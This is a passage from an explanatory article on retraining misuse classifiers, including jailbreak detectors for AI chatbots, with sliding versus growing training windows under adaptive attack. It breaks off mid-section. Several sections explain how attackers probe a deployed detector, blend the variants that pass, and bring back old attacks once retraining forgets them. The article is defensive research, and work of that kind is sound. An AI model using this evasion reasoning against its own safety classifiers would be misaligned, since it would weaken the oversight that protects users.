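# Sliding or growing training windows for misuse classifiers facing adaptive attackers

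## What a training window is and why attackers complicate the choice

A misuse classifier is a trained model that labels an input or an account as malicious or benign. Antivirus companies run such classifiers on files, banks on card payments, social platforms on posts, and AI companies on requests to their models. In all of these settings, attackers who are blocked try another method. The operator therefore has to keep retraining the classifier, and each time has to decide how much past data to use.

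### How a detector is built and rebuilt

Suppose a company uses a detector to screen harmful requests to its AI chatbot. To build the first version, reviewers label a month of past requests as harmful or harmless. A training program then adjusts the detector's parameters until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The detector scores each new request, and the service blocks any request that scores above a chosen threshold. At the end of each week, the company adds newly labelled requests to its collection and trains a new version for the following week's traffic.

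This arrangement follows an experiment in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an AI model past its safety training. The dataset covers ten months of 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The drift in the dataset is partly reconstructed, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 prompts on a sharing website, weighted by how many votes each prompt had or was gaining on a given day. Still, malware researchers also see detectors get worse over time, which is the reason to retrain them.

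Two rates describe how well a version works. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate) is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so comparing two training sets fairly means fixing one rate, usually the false positive rate, and comparing the other.

A misuse classifier needs a very low false positive rate when misuse is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations in which about 0.002%, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 20 violations. A detector that catches 95% of violations and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 19 of them, along with about 1,000 innocent conversations. Malware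 is much more common among Android apps. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates of the malicious share that ranged from 6% to 16%, and settled on 10% for its own data. In a million apps with that share, the same detector would flag 95,000 malicious apps and only 900 harmless ones.

A third quantity is label delay, the time between an input's arrival and when the operator learns its correct label. Reviewers take days or weeks to work through a queue, and some cases need an investigation, so the operator knows least about the newest traffic.

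### Sliding and growing windows

A sliding window contains only the most recent training examples, and the operator drops the oldest at each retraining. A growing window keeps every past example and adds the new ones. The table shows both for the weekly detector, with a four-week sliding window and, for simplicity, no label delay.

| Retraining at the end of | Sliding window trains on | Growing window trains on | New version handles |
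|---|---|---|---|
| week 4 | weeks 1–4 | weeks 1–4 | week 5 |
| week 5 | weeks 2–5 | weeks 1–5 | week 6 |
| week 12 | weeks 9–12 | weeks 1–12 | week 13 |
| week 52 | weeks 49–52 | weeks 1–52 | week 53 |

The two windows are identical until the sliding one fills up. After that, the sliding version appends each new batch, trims the collection to its maximum size, and refits the model on what remains, as *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes. Label delay shifts both windows back. If reviewers need two weeks to label new data, the retraining at the end of week 12 can use labels only up to week 10. A four-week sliding window then covers weeks 7 to 10, and the detector starts week 13 without having trained on anything from weeks 11 and 12.

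A sliding window rests on the assumption that the next input will come from the same source as the latest ones. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, observed that most methods for changing data make this assumption and that researchers rarely state it. It is often good enough when nobody is working against the classifier, and the choice of window can then depend on the resources each uses. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, compared the two windows on models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs in data centres. Unlike an attacker, a failing disk does not adjust its behaviour to the model. Training only on recent data cut energy use by up to 25%, and earlier research on the same kind of model had found that either window maintained performance over time.

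### Three kinds of change

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier receives, or in how inputs relate to their correct labels. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a change in the joint probability $P(X, y)$, where $X$ is the input as the classifier receives it and $y$ is the correct label. Security researchers usually use the term for every such change, as *Transcending Transcend* (2020) notes. This broad usage is unhelpful for choosing a training window, because some drift makes the labels on old examples wrong and some only makes the examples less typical.

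The first kind of change affects only the inputs. $P(X)$ changes, while $P(y \mid X)$, the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day in November 2026 were specifically about elections or voting, compared with 0.51% in the sample the company had published in October. A question about how to register to vote was harmless in spring and still harmless in November. A detector that has seen few such questions may handle them badly, but adding new examples fixes this. The old examples remain correct, though they resemble current traffic less.

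The mix of malicious and benign can also change while each class looks as it did before. Here $P(y)$ moves and $P(X \mid y)$ does not. Old examples again keep their correct labels, though a subtlety arises with ambiguous inputs, since *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that $P(y \mid X)$ need not stay the same in this case. If attacks become rarer, a borderline request is more likely to be innocent than it used to be. The operator can correct for this without discarding anything. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the adjustment, which follows from Bayes' theorem; for two classes, with $\pi$ as the malicious share, it reads

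$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Suppose 10% of the training examples were malicious and the detector gives a request even odds of being malicious. If only 1% of live traffic is malicious, the corrected odds are 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. To make this correction, the operator has to know or estimate the malicious share of live traffic.

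Old examples become wrong when the correct label for a given input changes, which can happen overnight. *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026) announced rules that took effect on November 12, 2026. Under these rules, political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported. A campaign's request for messages tailored to particular voters was a violation on November 11, but the same request could be acceptable a day later, depending on the details. A detector trained on a growing window would keep learning the old label until somebody relabelled or removed those examples. A four-week sliding window would drop them within a month, but it would also drop all other examples more than four weeks old.

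The literature disagrees about which kind of change attackers cause. *ADAPT* (2025) treats the evolution of malware as a change in the relationship between features and labels. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that the sources of drift in malware affect only the distribution of the inputs. Piet and colleagues likewise assume that the label of a given prompt never changes. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different views of what counts as the input. A program that steals passwords is malicious in any year, so the label of the full file stays the same. But a classifier usually receives a summary of the program, such as the permissions it asks for and the system functions it calls. A new piece of malware can have the same summary as an old, legitimate application, so the correct label for that summary can change.

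The distinction matters to an operator who is about to delete a year of labelled attacks, because the operator needs to know whether those labels are still correct. Žliobaitė argued that it matters little in practice, since Bayes' theorem relates all these probabilities, and that is fair when the goal is only to notice that a classifier has got worse.

### Drift that depends on the classifier

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes three features that distinguish the drift attackers cause, which it calls adversarial drift. Only the malicious inputs change. The changes depend on the deployed classifier, because the attacker studies it before trying to evade it. The attacker always aims to defeat that classifier, so a change that leaves its performance intact does not count as adversarial drift.

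They also describe how such an attack can work against a classifier whose workings the attacker cannot see. The attacker submits variations of one sample and notes which ones pass as legitimate. The attacker then blends those variations and adds small random changes to produce a large, diverse set of new attacks. Malware developers do something similar by hand. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they often submit drafts to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

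In a small example from Sethi and Kantardzic, the same attacker with the same goal produces different drift depending on which classifier is deployed. Suppose every input has two features, each 0 or 1, and legitimate inputs look like (1, 1) while malicious ones look like (0, 0). If the classifier checks both features, an attacker who probes it long enough learns to send (1, 1), which is identical to legitimate traffic. If the classifier checks only the first feature, (1, 0) and (1, 1) both pass, and probing can't reveal what a legitimate second feature looks like. Some of the resulting attacks will be (1, 0), and the operator can later tell these from legitimate traffic and retrain. If every attack becomes (1, 1), neither a sliding nor a growing window helps, because neither old nor new examples give the classifier a way to separate attacks from legitimate traffic, and the operator has to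 find new features.

By contrast, people asking where to vote during the Election Day surge would have asked the same questions whatever detector was running, and training a new version on that week's traffic would not have caused them to rephrase. Sethi and Kantardzic observe that most methods for handling drift treat all change this way, as a benign shift that an updated model will fix. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who observes what the classifier blocks and changes behaviour in response, so each update also gives the attacker something new to probe. The training window helps determine what the classifier recognises, so the attacker can react to it too.

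Real traffic seldom fits this description exactly. Benign inputs change at the same time as malicious ones, and some attackers are reacting to a different defence. Piet and colleagues assume that the people writing jailbreaks do not know about the detector, and say that jailbreaks evolved because AI companies trained the models themselves to resist known ones. Their data therefore show how fast attacks change when the target is the chatbot, but are weaker evidence about attackers who probe the detector.

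### Obsolete attacks and forgotten ones

Suppose that in week 3 the weekly detector's service receives a burst of requests that hide a harmful question inside a role-play script. Reviewers label them, the next version blocks them, and the senders give up. With a four-week sliding window, the scripts leave the training set at the end of week 7, so the version that handles week 8 isn't trained on them. It may still recognise them if newer attacks are similar. With a growing window, the scripts are still in the training set in week 52, although nobody has sent one for eleven months.

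There is a good case for dropping old examples of an attack that has vanished from the traffic, because they take up training time that the operator could spend on current attacks. According to *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022), a malware classifier can accumulate upwards of a billion samples over its lifetime. Frequent retraining on all of them is very expensive.

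Old attack examples are worth keeping if the attacks vanished because the classifier was catching them, since attackers may return to them once it no longer does. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a retrograde malware attack. A vendor updates its detector on only the latest samples, the detector loses the ability to recognise older malware, and attackers bring that malware back, unchanged or slightly modified, instead of writing something new. Drift researchers have long known that patterns can disappear and recur. Žliobaitė gives the example of a news reader who looks up racing drivers' biographies in the days after a race, so the interest returns with the racing calendar. An attack may instead return because the operator has retrained the classifier.

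Recent data alone cannot show whether to keep old examples of an attack. If an operator sees no role-play scripts for six months, attackers may have lost interest in the method, or a few failed attempts may have taught them that the detector blocks it. Keeping the old examples has drawbacks and no benefit in the first case, but in the second, deleting them leads attackers to resume as soon as the retrained classifier stops detecting the method.

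## Setting the window length from the speed of drift

If blocked attackers never returned to old methods, the right window would depend on how many examples the classifier needs and how fast traffic changes. Learning theorists have studied this simpler problem since 1991. They have a formula for setting the window when the operator knows the speed of drift, and algorithms for when the operator doesn't.

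### Too few examples or too old

Suppose the operator trains on the latest $r$ labelled examples. If $r$ is small, a poor classifier may do well on them by luck, which causes sampling error. If $r$ is large, many examples come from older traffic that differs from today's, which causes drift error.

Sampling error depends on how flexible the model class is, meaning the set of classifiers that training can choose from. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, $v$, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that flag any request whose score exceeds some cut-off have $v = 1$, because they can give a single request either label but cannot flag the lower-scoring of two requests and pass the higher-scoring one. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, has a VC dimension one higher than its number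 of features. With $r$ examples, the measured error rate of every classifier in the class lies within about $\sqrt{v/r}$ of its true error rate over the period the window covers.

For drift error, let $D$ be the most that any classifier's error rate can change between one example and the next. On traffic from $t$ examples ago, error rates differ from today's by at most $tD$, so a window of $r$ examples adds at most $rD$. As Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, explain, the best window minimises the sum

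$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{r}} + rD.$$

Up to constant factors, this sum limits the excess error, which is how much more often the trained classifier is wrong on current traffic than the best classifier in its class. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r = (v/4D^2)^{1/3}$, so the best window is of order $(v/D^2)^{1/3}$ and the excess error is of order $(vD)^{1/3}$. Theorists proved in the 1990s that no method can improve on this cube root in the worst case.

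A linear classifier with nine features has $v = 10$. If $D = 0.0001$, error rates can change by one percentage point over 100 examples.

| Window $r$ | Sampling error $\sqrt{v/r}$ | Drift error $rD$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,300 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

These figures are upper bounds with the constants set to 1, so a bound of 0.19 doesn't predict that the detector will get 19% of requests wrong. A bound above 1 is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The calculation may be useless for a neural network, since its VC dimension usually grows with its number of parameters. With $v$ at one million and the same $D$, the sum exceeds 1 for every window.

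The formula is more informative about proportions than about absolute values. If drift becomes eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the bound doubles. Moderate errors in window length matter little, because using half or twice the best length raises the bound by only about 15%.

The formula gives the window length in examples, whereas operators usually think in weeks. Suppose a service starts labelling eight times as many requests per week while traffic changes at the same weekly pace. Drift per example falls to an eighth, so the best window contains four times as many examples but spans half as many weeks. A large service should therefore drop examples sooner, in calendar time, than a small one. Label delay doesn't change the best $r$. If the newest $L$ examples have no labels yet, every training example is $L$ steps older, which adds $LD$ to the bound.

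The bound also counts all mistakes alike, which is a more serious problem for misuse detection. If 1% of requests are malicious, a detector that flags nothing is wrong only 1% of the time, far below the 0.19 in the table. If attackers replaced all their methods and the detection rate fell from 95% to zero, the overall error rate would change by no more than one percentage point. A small $D$ is therefore not evidence that old attack examples are still useful. The operator has to track malicious examples separately, and these are fewer and vary more.

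### When the operator doesn't know the speed

An operator seldom knows $D$ and often cannot estimate it, because each moment supplies only one example. An earlier method, in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), could adapt to unknown drift, but its guarantee relied on labels without noise. Mazzetto and Upfal removed that restriction with an algorithm that never estimates the drift:

1. Start with the newest example, so $r = 1$.
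2. Compare the newest $r$ examples with the newest $2r$. Their disagreement is the largest gap, over all classifiers in the class, between a classifier's error rates on the two samples.
3. If the disagreement is at most $4S(r)$, where $S(r)$ is the bound on sampling error for $r$ examples, double $r$ and repeat step 2.
4. If the disagreement is larger, or the data run out, stop and train on the newest $r$ examples.

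Doubling the window cuts the sampling error by about 29%. The drift error it adds is at most the difference between the underlying traffic in the shorter and longer windows, which the algorithm estimates by comparing their samples. When the samples disagree only slightly, the algorithm's error bound for the longer window is no worse than for the shorter one. When they disagree a lot, traffic somewhere in the last $2r$ examples differed from today's by more than $S(r)$, and every longer window would also include that traffic.

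The operator can carry out step 2 with one round of training instead of checking every classifier in the class. The operator takes the newest $2r$ examples, flips the labels on the newer half and trains on the result. If both halves follow the same pattern, the flipped labels contradict the others, and no classifier can get below 50% error except by chance. If the pattern has changed, some classifier can fit both the older half and the flipped newer half. The disagreement is $\tfrac{1}{2} - e$, where $e$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier achieves on this set. Finding $e$ exactly is too slow for many kinds of model, but an approximation also works, though with a weaker guarantee.

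Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any window, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. If traffic has not drifted, the algorithm keeps more than half of the history and does about as well as a growing window.

The constant factor is substantial, as the earlier example shows. Suppose one classifier's error rate rises steadily by 0.0001 per example, and simplify $S(r)$ to $\sqrt{v/r}$. At $r = 2{,}048$ the disagreement is about 0.10 and the threshold is 0.28, so the window doubles. At $r = 4{,}096$ the disagreement is 0.205, which exceeds the threshold of 0.198, so the algorithm stops. It returns a window more than six times the best length, with a bound of 0.46 instead of 0.19. The extra terms in the full formula for $S(r)$ make the algorithm stop even later. An operator who borrows the idea would probably want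 a stricter threshold, tuned on past data.

Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, addressed one cause of this looseness by estimating the sampling error from the data instead of using a worst-case figure. The method applies to the simpler task of estimating how often each category occurs and, unlike the earlier method, works even when new categories appear. Counts of attacks by type would be data of this kind.

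### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a related method that needs less computation and tracks a single average. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how quickly the data will change. An operator can feed it a 1 for each mistake the detector makes and a 0 for each correct decision. ADWIN adds each result to its window and tests ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest results and tests again. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, and the operator can retrain on data from the period it still covers.

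In its simplest form, the threshold for parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$ results, with $n = n_0 + n_1$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm. With 1,000 results in each part and $\delta = 0.05$, the error rate has to move by about 11 percentage points before ADWIN reacts. With 10,000 in each part, about 4 points are enough.

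ADWIN has proven bounds on both false alarms and missed changes, and Lu and colleagues list several later methods that build on it. It works for any quantity with a fixed range, which is one reason *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses it. But ADWIN tracks only the errors of the deployed detector, while Mazzetto and Upfal's test compares the two samples on every classifier in the class. ADWIN therefore misses a change that doesn't affect the deployed detector's errors but would make a different classifier better. Because attacks are rare, it makes more sense to run ADWIN on the miss rate among confirmed attacks than on the overall error rate, though those results arrive late because labels are delayed.

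### Newer theory and the case for longer windows

Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the cube-root rule discards too much data when drift is slow or harmless. The rule treats every change in error rates as harmful, including changes that don't alter which classifier is best. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, studied this problem for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $p$ features. If only the amount of random noise changes, the best predictor stays the same and the whole history is useful. The same holds if only the mix of inputs changes, provided the true relationship is linear. The standard measure of drift still rises in both cases, so a window based on it would discard useful data.

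When the relationship itself drifts slowly, they found that the error from drift grows with the square of the distance the best predictor has moved. If $\kappa$ is the drift per step, the older analysis balances $p/r$ against $\kappa r$, while theirs balances $p/r$ against $\kappa^2 r^2$. With $p = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.0001$, and ignoring constants, the best window is about 316 examples under the older analysis and 1,000 under the new one. Their proofs concern squared error in regression, so these numbers do not apply to a misuse classifier. The argument about harmless drift still seems relevant to changes like the Election Day surge, which left old labels correct.

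The best window length also depends on the direction of drift, which its speed doesn't measure. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a case in which the correct labels in two small regions of the input space keep flipping back and forth. Traffic changes by $D$ at every step but never gets further than $D$ from its current state. With the numbers used above, the cube-root rule would keep about 630 examples and give a bound of 0.19, whereas a growing window of 100,000 examples would give a bound of about 0.01. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model that learns a series of tasks. Steady drift in one direction favours the shortest window, while drift that wanders like a random walk favours one of intermediate length.

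*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the current value of a quantity from its history without an explicit window. The method breaks the history into wavelets, which are short patterns at different time-scales, removes those too weak to distinguish from noise, and computes the estimate from the rest. With the simplest wavelets, it achieves Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee in one round of training, while the doubling algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the history's length. More elaborate wavelets can follow a trend that an average over a window would lag behind.

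The achievable error also depends on label quality. If some classifier in the class fits every label perfectly, the achievable error is of order $(vD)^{1/2}$, which is 0.03 in the example, against 0.1 for the cube root. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square root also holds when labels are wrong at random, as long as each is more likely right than wrong, but the method that achieves it can take exponential time. For linear classifiers whose examples all lie some distance from the boundary, the paper gives a fast algorithm whose error scales as $D^{1/3}$, and evidence that no fast algorithm can do better. In practice, the cube root therefore still applies, at least where labels contain mistakes.

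### What an adaptive attacker does to the assumptions

Mazzetto and Upfal allow traffic to change between examples but assume that the examples are independent, so earlier ones have no influence on which input comes next. An adaptive adversary violates this assumption because past examples determine the detector, which in turn determines the next attack. Sampling error normally does limited damage because few inputs fall where the classifier has learned the wrong rule, but attackers search for those regions and send their inputs there.

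The matching lower bound does not cover this situation either. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that every learning algorithm does about as badly as the upper bound permits on some pattern of drift. That pattern can be chosen to exploit the algorithm's general weaknesses, but it is fixed before the first example arrives, whereas an attacker who probes the finished detector has more information.

Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, relax the assumption of independence by letting examples depend on each other if the dependence fades as the time between them grows. Their method trains on every $k$-th example in the window, so that those used are nearly independent. Fading dependence suits weather or prices better than attackers, who may remember for a year which methods a detector blocked. Their main guarantee also requires the average speed of drift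 to fall over time, but attackers have no reason to change their methods more slowly.

A separate body of work studies performative drift, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) treats contests with adversaries as inherently performative. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, separates drift with outside causes from drift caused by the learner's own actions. She proves that measured performance can differ from performance on the next step's data by order $T^{-1/2} + C_T/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $C_T$ is the total drift from both sources. She also shows that past performance alone may not reveal this drift effect. Her result limits how far an operator can trust recent measurements, but it does not give a window length.

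This affects the choice of window mainly because $D$ is no longer a fixed property of the traffic. Suppose an operator measures slow drift while using a growing window, and the formula then recommends keeping only the latest 630 examples. Drift may have been slow only because the growing window kept old attacks blocked. Once the operator shortens the window, those attacks can return, and the measured speed no longer applies. ADWIN would detect the resulting rise in errors, if attackers have not manipulated its inputs, but would not identify its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish drift that a model caused from drift that would have happened anyway.

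The other troublesome assumption is that the training set is one unbroken stretch ending now. If an attack from six months ago returns, the operator can recover its old examples only by extending the window over everything in between. A few weeks of unusual traffic in that interval can trigger the doubling algorithm's stopping test, which cuts off all earlier data, however relevant. ADWIN has the same limitation and cannot recover old results once it has dropped them.

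Weighted training relaxes this restriction by giving each example its own weight. A sliding window is the special case in which recent examples share equal weight and all others get zero. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a procedure that ranges from pooling all data, through reducing weights gradually with age, to using only the latest data. The analysis in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) covers more general weights, so in principle a training set could combine last month's traffic with a set of attacks from a year ago. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. With 630 recent examples at full weight and 1,000 old ones at a tenth of that weight, the effective sample size is about 830. The theory does not determine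 which old examples should get weight, and Brock and Nagler expect users to settle that by testing on past data. Lu and colleagues treat recurring patterns as a separate type of drift because the task there is to find the past period that best matches the present, which may not be the most recent one.

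## Checking whether older examples have become misleading

An operator who wants to keep some old examples can't tell from age alone which ones are still safe to train on. An old example is misleading if most inputs that look the same to the classifier would get the other label today. Examples of an attack that has vanished are rare but not misleading if the same inputs would still get the same label.

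### How old examples come to mislead

The simplest reason older examples become misleading is a change in the written rules, such as Anthropic's new policy on vote targeting. A new rule usually covers one topic, so the operator can search for the affected examples and relabel them instead of deleting all the data from a period. Standards also change without a new policy. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) mentions slurs that people have reclaimed, which changes how offensive they seem.

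Benign users may also take up something that used to mark attacks, or the meaning of a feature may change. In Britain, "gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult. Software updates can similarly change what a technical feature indicates. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, compared two versions of Airpush, a family of Android adware. The 2014 version used a timer to notify users every 24 hours. A later version had to work around Android 8.0's limits on background activity and relied on a permission that keeps the phone awake. Legitimate apps that run in the background presumably had to adapt to the same limits, so a given permission may become a stronger or weaker sign of malware after an update.

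Correctly labelled old examples can still do harm if the model is too simple to fit old and new attacks at once. Suppose a growing window contains 9,900 attacks of an old type and 100 of a new type, and no setting of a linear classifier's weights catches both without flagging too many benign inputs. Training minimises the average error, so it will favour the old type and miss the new one, even if half of current attacks are new. A sliding window with 100 of each would remove that bias, as would giving the new attacks more weight. A larger model might fit both types.

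When the share of attacks changes, by contrast, the classifier needs a new threshold or, equivalently, the Bayes correction to the odds, with the growing window's overall share of attacks as the old share. This correction is unlikely to be enough for Android malware, however. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025) tested nine algorithms on two datasets and found that rebalancing the classes helped with the imbalance but did not fully solve drift.

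### A feature that changes sides

Suppose that in year 1 attackers often hide harmful questions in encoded text, which looks like random letters until decoded. Encoded text appears in 600 of 1,000 attacks and 180 of 9,000 benign requests, so 77% of the requests that contain it are attacks. In year 2 most attackers stop using it, while software developers start pasting encoded files into their requests. Encoded text now appears in 50 of 1,000 attacks and 1,800 of 9,000 benign requests, so only 2.7% of the requests that contain it are attacks. If a classifier trains on both years and its only input is whether a request contains encoded text, it will estimate that 25% of the requests that do are attacks (650 of 2,630).

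Pooling the data also gives the wrong direction for the link between encoded text and attacks. In year 2, requests with encoded text are less likely to be attacks than requests without it (2.7% against 11.7%), but in the pooled data they appear more likely (25% against 8%). The table shows what happens to a growing window if every later year looks like year 2.

| Training data | Attacks among requests with encoded text | Attacks among requests without it |
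|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 76.9% | 4.3% |
| Years 1–2 | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Years 1–3 | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| Years 1–4 | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| Years 1–5 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Years 1–10 | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| Year 2 only | 2.7% | 11.7% |

The growing window needs five years of data to get the order right, and thirteen before its estimate for encoded text falls below twice the true figure. After $n$ years of the new pattern, the estimate is too high by

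$$\frac{600+50n}{780+1{,}850n}-\frac{50}{1{,}850}\approx\frac{579}{780+1{,}850n},$$

so halving the error takes roughly twice as much new data. If the service retrains once a year and blocks anything that scores above 12%, it will block every request with encoded text in years 2, 3 and 4. That means blocking 1,800 harmless requests a year, a false positive rate of 20%, to stop 50 attacks. With a one-year sliding window the same mistake would last only through year 2.

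The sliding window fixes the error but also discards the rest of the year 1 data. Richer features could fix it while keeping that data. Pooling two years does no harm if, among inputs with the same feature values, the share of attacks is the same in both years. Suppose the service decodes the text before classifying it, and the attacks contain harmful questions while the developers' files contain only program settings. The year 1 attacks then become useful examples of encoded harmful questions, and they no longer make the classifier more likely to flag the developers' files.

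Another option is to add a time marker that records each example's year. This helps little if the model can only add the marker's effect to that of the other features, because the marker then raises or lowers all scores from a given year together. The model has to be able to learn a separate weight for encoded text in each year. It can then learn 77% for year 1 and 2.7% for year 2, and the operator sets the marker to year 2 when scoring new requests. Allowing separate weights for every feature would amount to training a separate model for each year, and the old data would no longer help. It makes more sense to allow them only for features whose link to the label has clearly changed.

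### Abusive language over time

Most of the measured losses in detecting abusive language look more like the result of too few new examples than of misleading old ones, although misleading examples seem likely there because words and norms both change.

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) split each of five datasets, covering four languages, in two ways. A random split trains on posts from the whole period, while a chronological split trains on the earliest 70% and tests on the latest 15%. On about 16,900 English tweets spanning 33 months, the classifier detected 84% of abuse with the random split and 40% with the chronological one. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, rose from 83% to 88%. The classifier trained on older tweets therefore missed more of the new abuse, but its flags were no less reliable than those of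 the classifier trained on the random split.

Much of the new abuse was aimed at contestants on an Australian cooking show, which became a topic only near the end of the dataset. Their names were not in the classifier's training data. The classifier did better on abusive tweets about the show that also contained a word found in older abuse, such as "girls". Jin and colleagues also tested a general-purpose language model without training it on this dataset. It scored higher on the later tweets than on the random sample, so the later tweets were not simply harder.

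They then removed topic words, most of them names and hashtags from the show, to see whether the classifier would decline less over time. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and detection rate are both high. The gap between the random and chronological splits shrank from 12.9 points to 9.9, but mostly because the score on the random split fell. The score on the chronological split rose by only 0.3 points. If old topic words had been seriously misleading, removing them should have helped more with the later tweets.

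The length of time a dataset covers is a poor guide to how much performance will fall. On Chinese posts about sexism that spanned eight years, F1 fell by only 0.7 points, about as much as on an English dataset that covered ten days. Jin and colleagues suggest that performance fell so little on the Chinese dataset because its makers had focused on a single kind of abuse and searched with general terms instead of the names of current events. A single event can reduce performance more than years of gradual change. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) found in *No Time Like the Present* that classifiers trained on German newspaper comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic did much worse on comments written during it.

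To find out whether old posts do harm, researchers have to add or remove them while keeping the new ones. An Italian experiment on tweets about immigrants, which Jin and colleagues discuss, did this with monthly batches of about 2,000 tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. The researchers trained one classifier on the latest month and another on all months so far (a growing window), and tested both on the following month. They used a language model pre-trained on Italian tweets and scored it by the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other tweets. The classifier with the growing window scored higher in all four months in which the two training sets differed, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. When the researchers added about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 to the growing window, the score fell in four months out of five, by 1.0 to 2.4 points. For a simpler linear classifier, the older tweets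 made almost no difference on average.

In this experiment, tweets from a few months earlier helped, while tweets from earlier years did slight harm. The harm may have come from format rather than age, because the older tweets were cut off at 140 characters and the newer ones were complete. An operator who has changed how the system records inputs could see the same effect and wrongly conclude that attackers had changed.

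The share of hateful tweets in the Italian data also fell, from 32.5% in September to 8.6% in February. Over those months, the precision of a classifier trained only on the 2015–2017 tweets fell from 60% to 22%, while its detection rate rose from 54% to 71%. If its detection rate and false positive rate had both stayed at their September values, the lower share of hateful tweets would by itself have reduced precision to 23%. Deleting old examples would not have prevented that drop, even though it looks like severe decay.

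The same problem affects the results in *Hatevolution*, which tests 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts fell for most of them, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on older word associations, such as gammon as food. That may be part of the explanation, but hateful posts also seem to have become rarer in the sample. One small model never correctly flagged a hateful post in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, the rise in its F1 on harmless posts from 0.67 to 0.83 implies that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. That shift alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts to about 0.63, if its detection and false positive rates had stayed at their 2017 levels.

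A word that acquires a hateful meaning often keeps its old one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compile a lexicon of 19 such English words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", and argue that filters based on fixed word lists flag too many harmless uses. An old post about snow still has the correct label, and a model that uses the whole sentence can learn from it. A model that only counts words has difficulty separating harmless uses from hateful ones, as did the classifier whose only input was whether a request contained encoded text.

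### Which malware causes the loss

Malware researchers can trace losses more precisely because they can sort malicious programs into families with shared code or behaviour. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues studied Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months and tested it on each later month. For each of those months, they also trained a second version on the same six months plus half of that month's apps, and tested both versions on the other half. When the second version did much better, they checked which families it caught that the first had missed.

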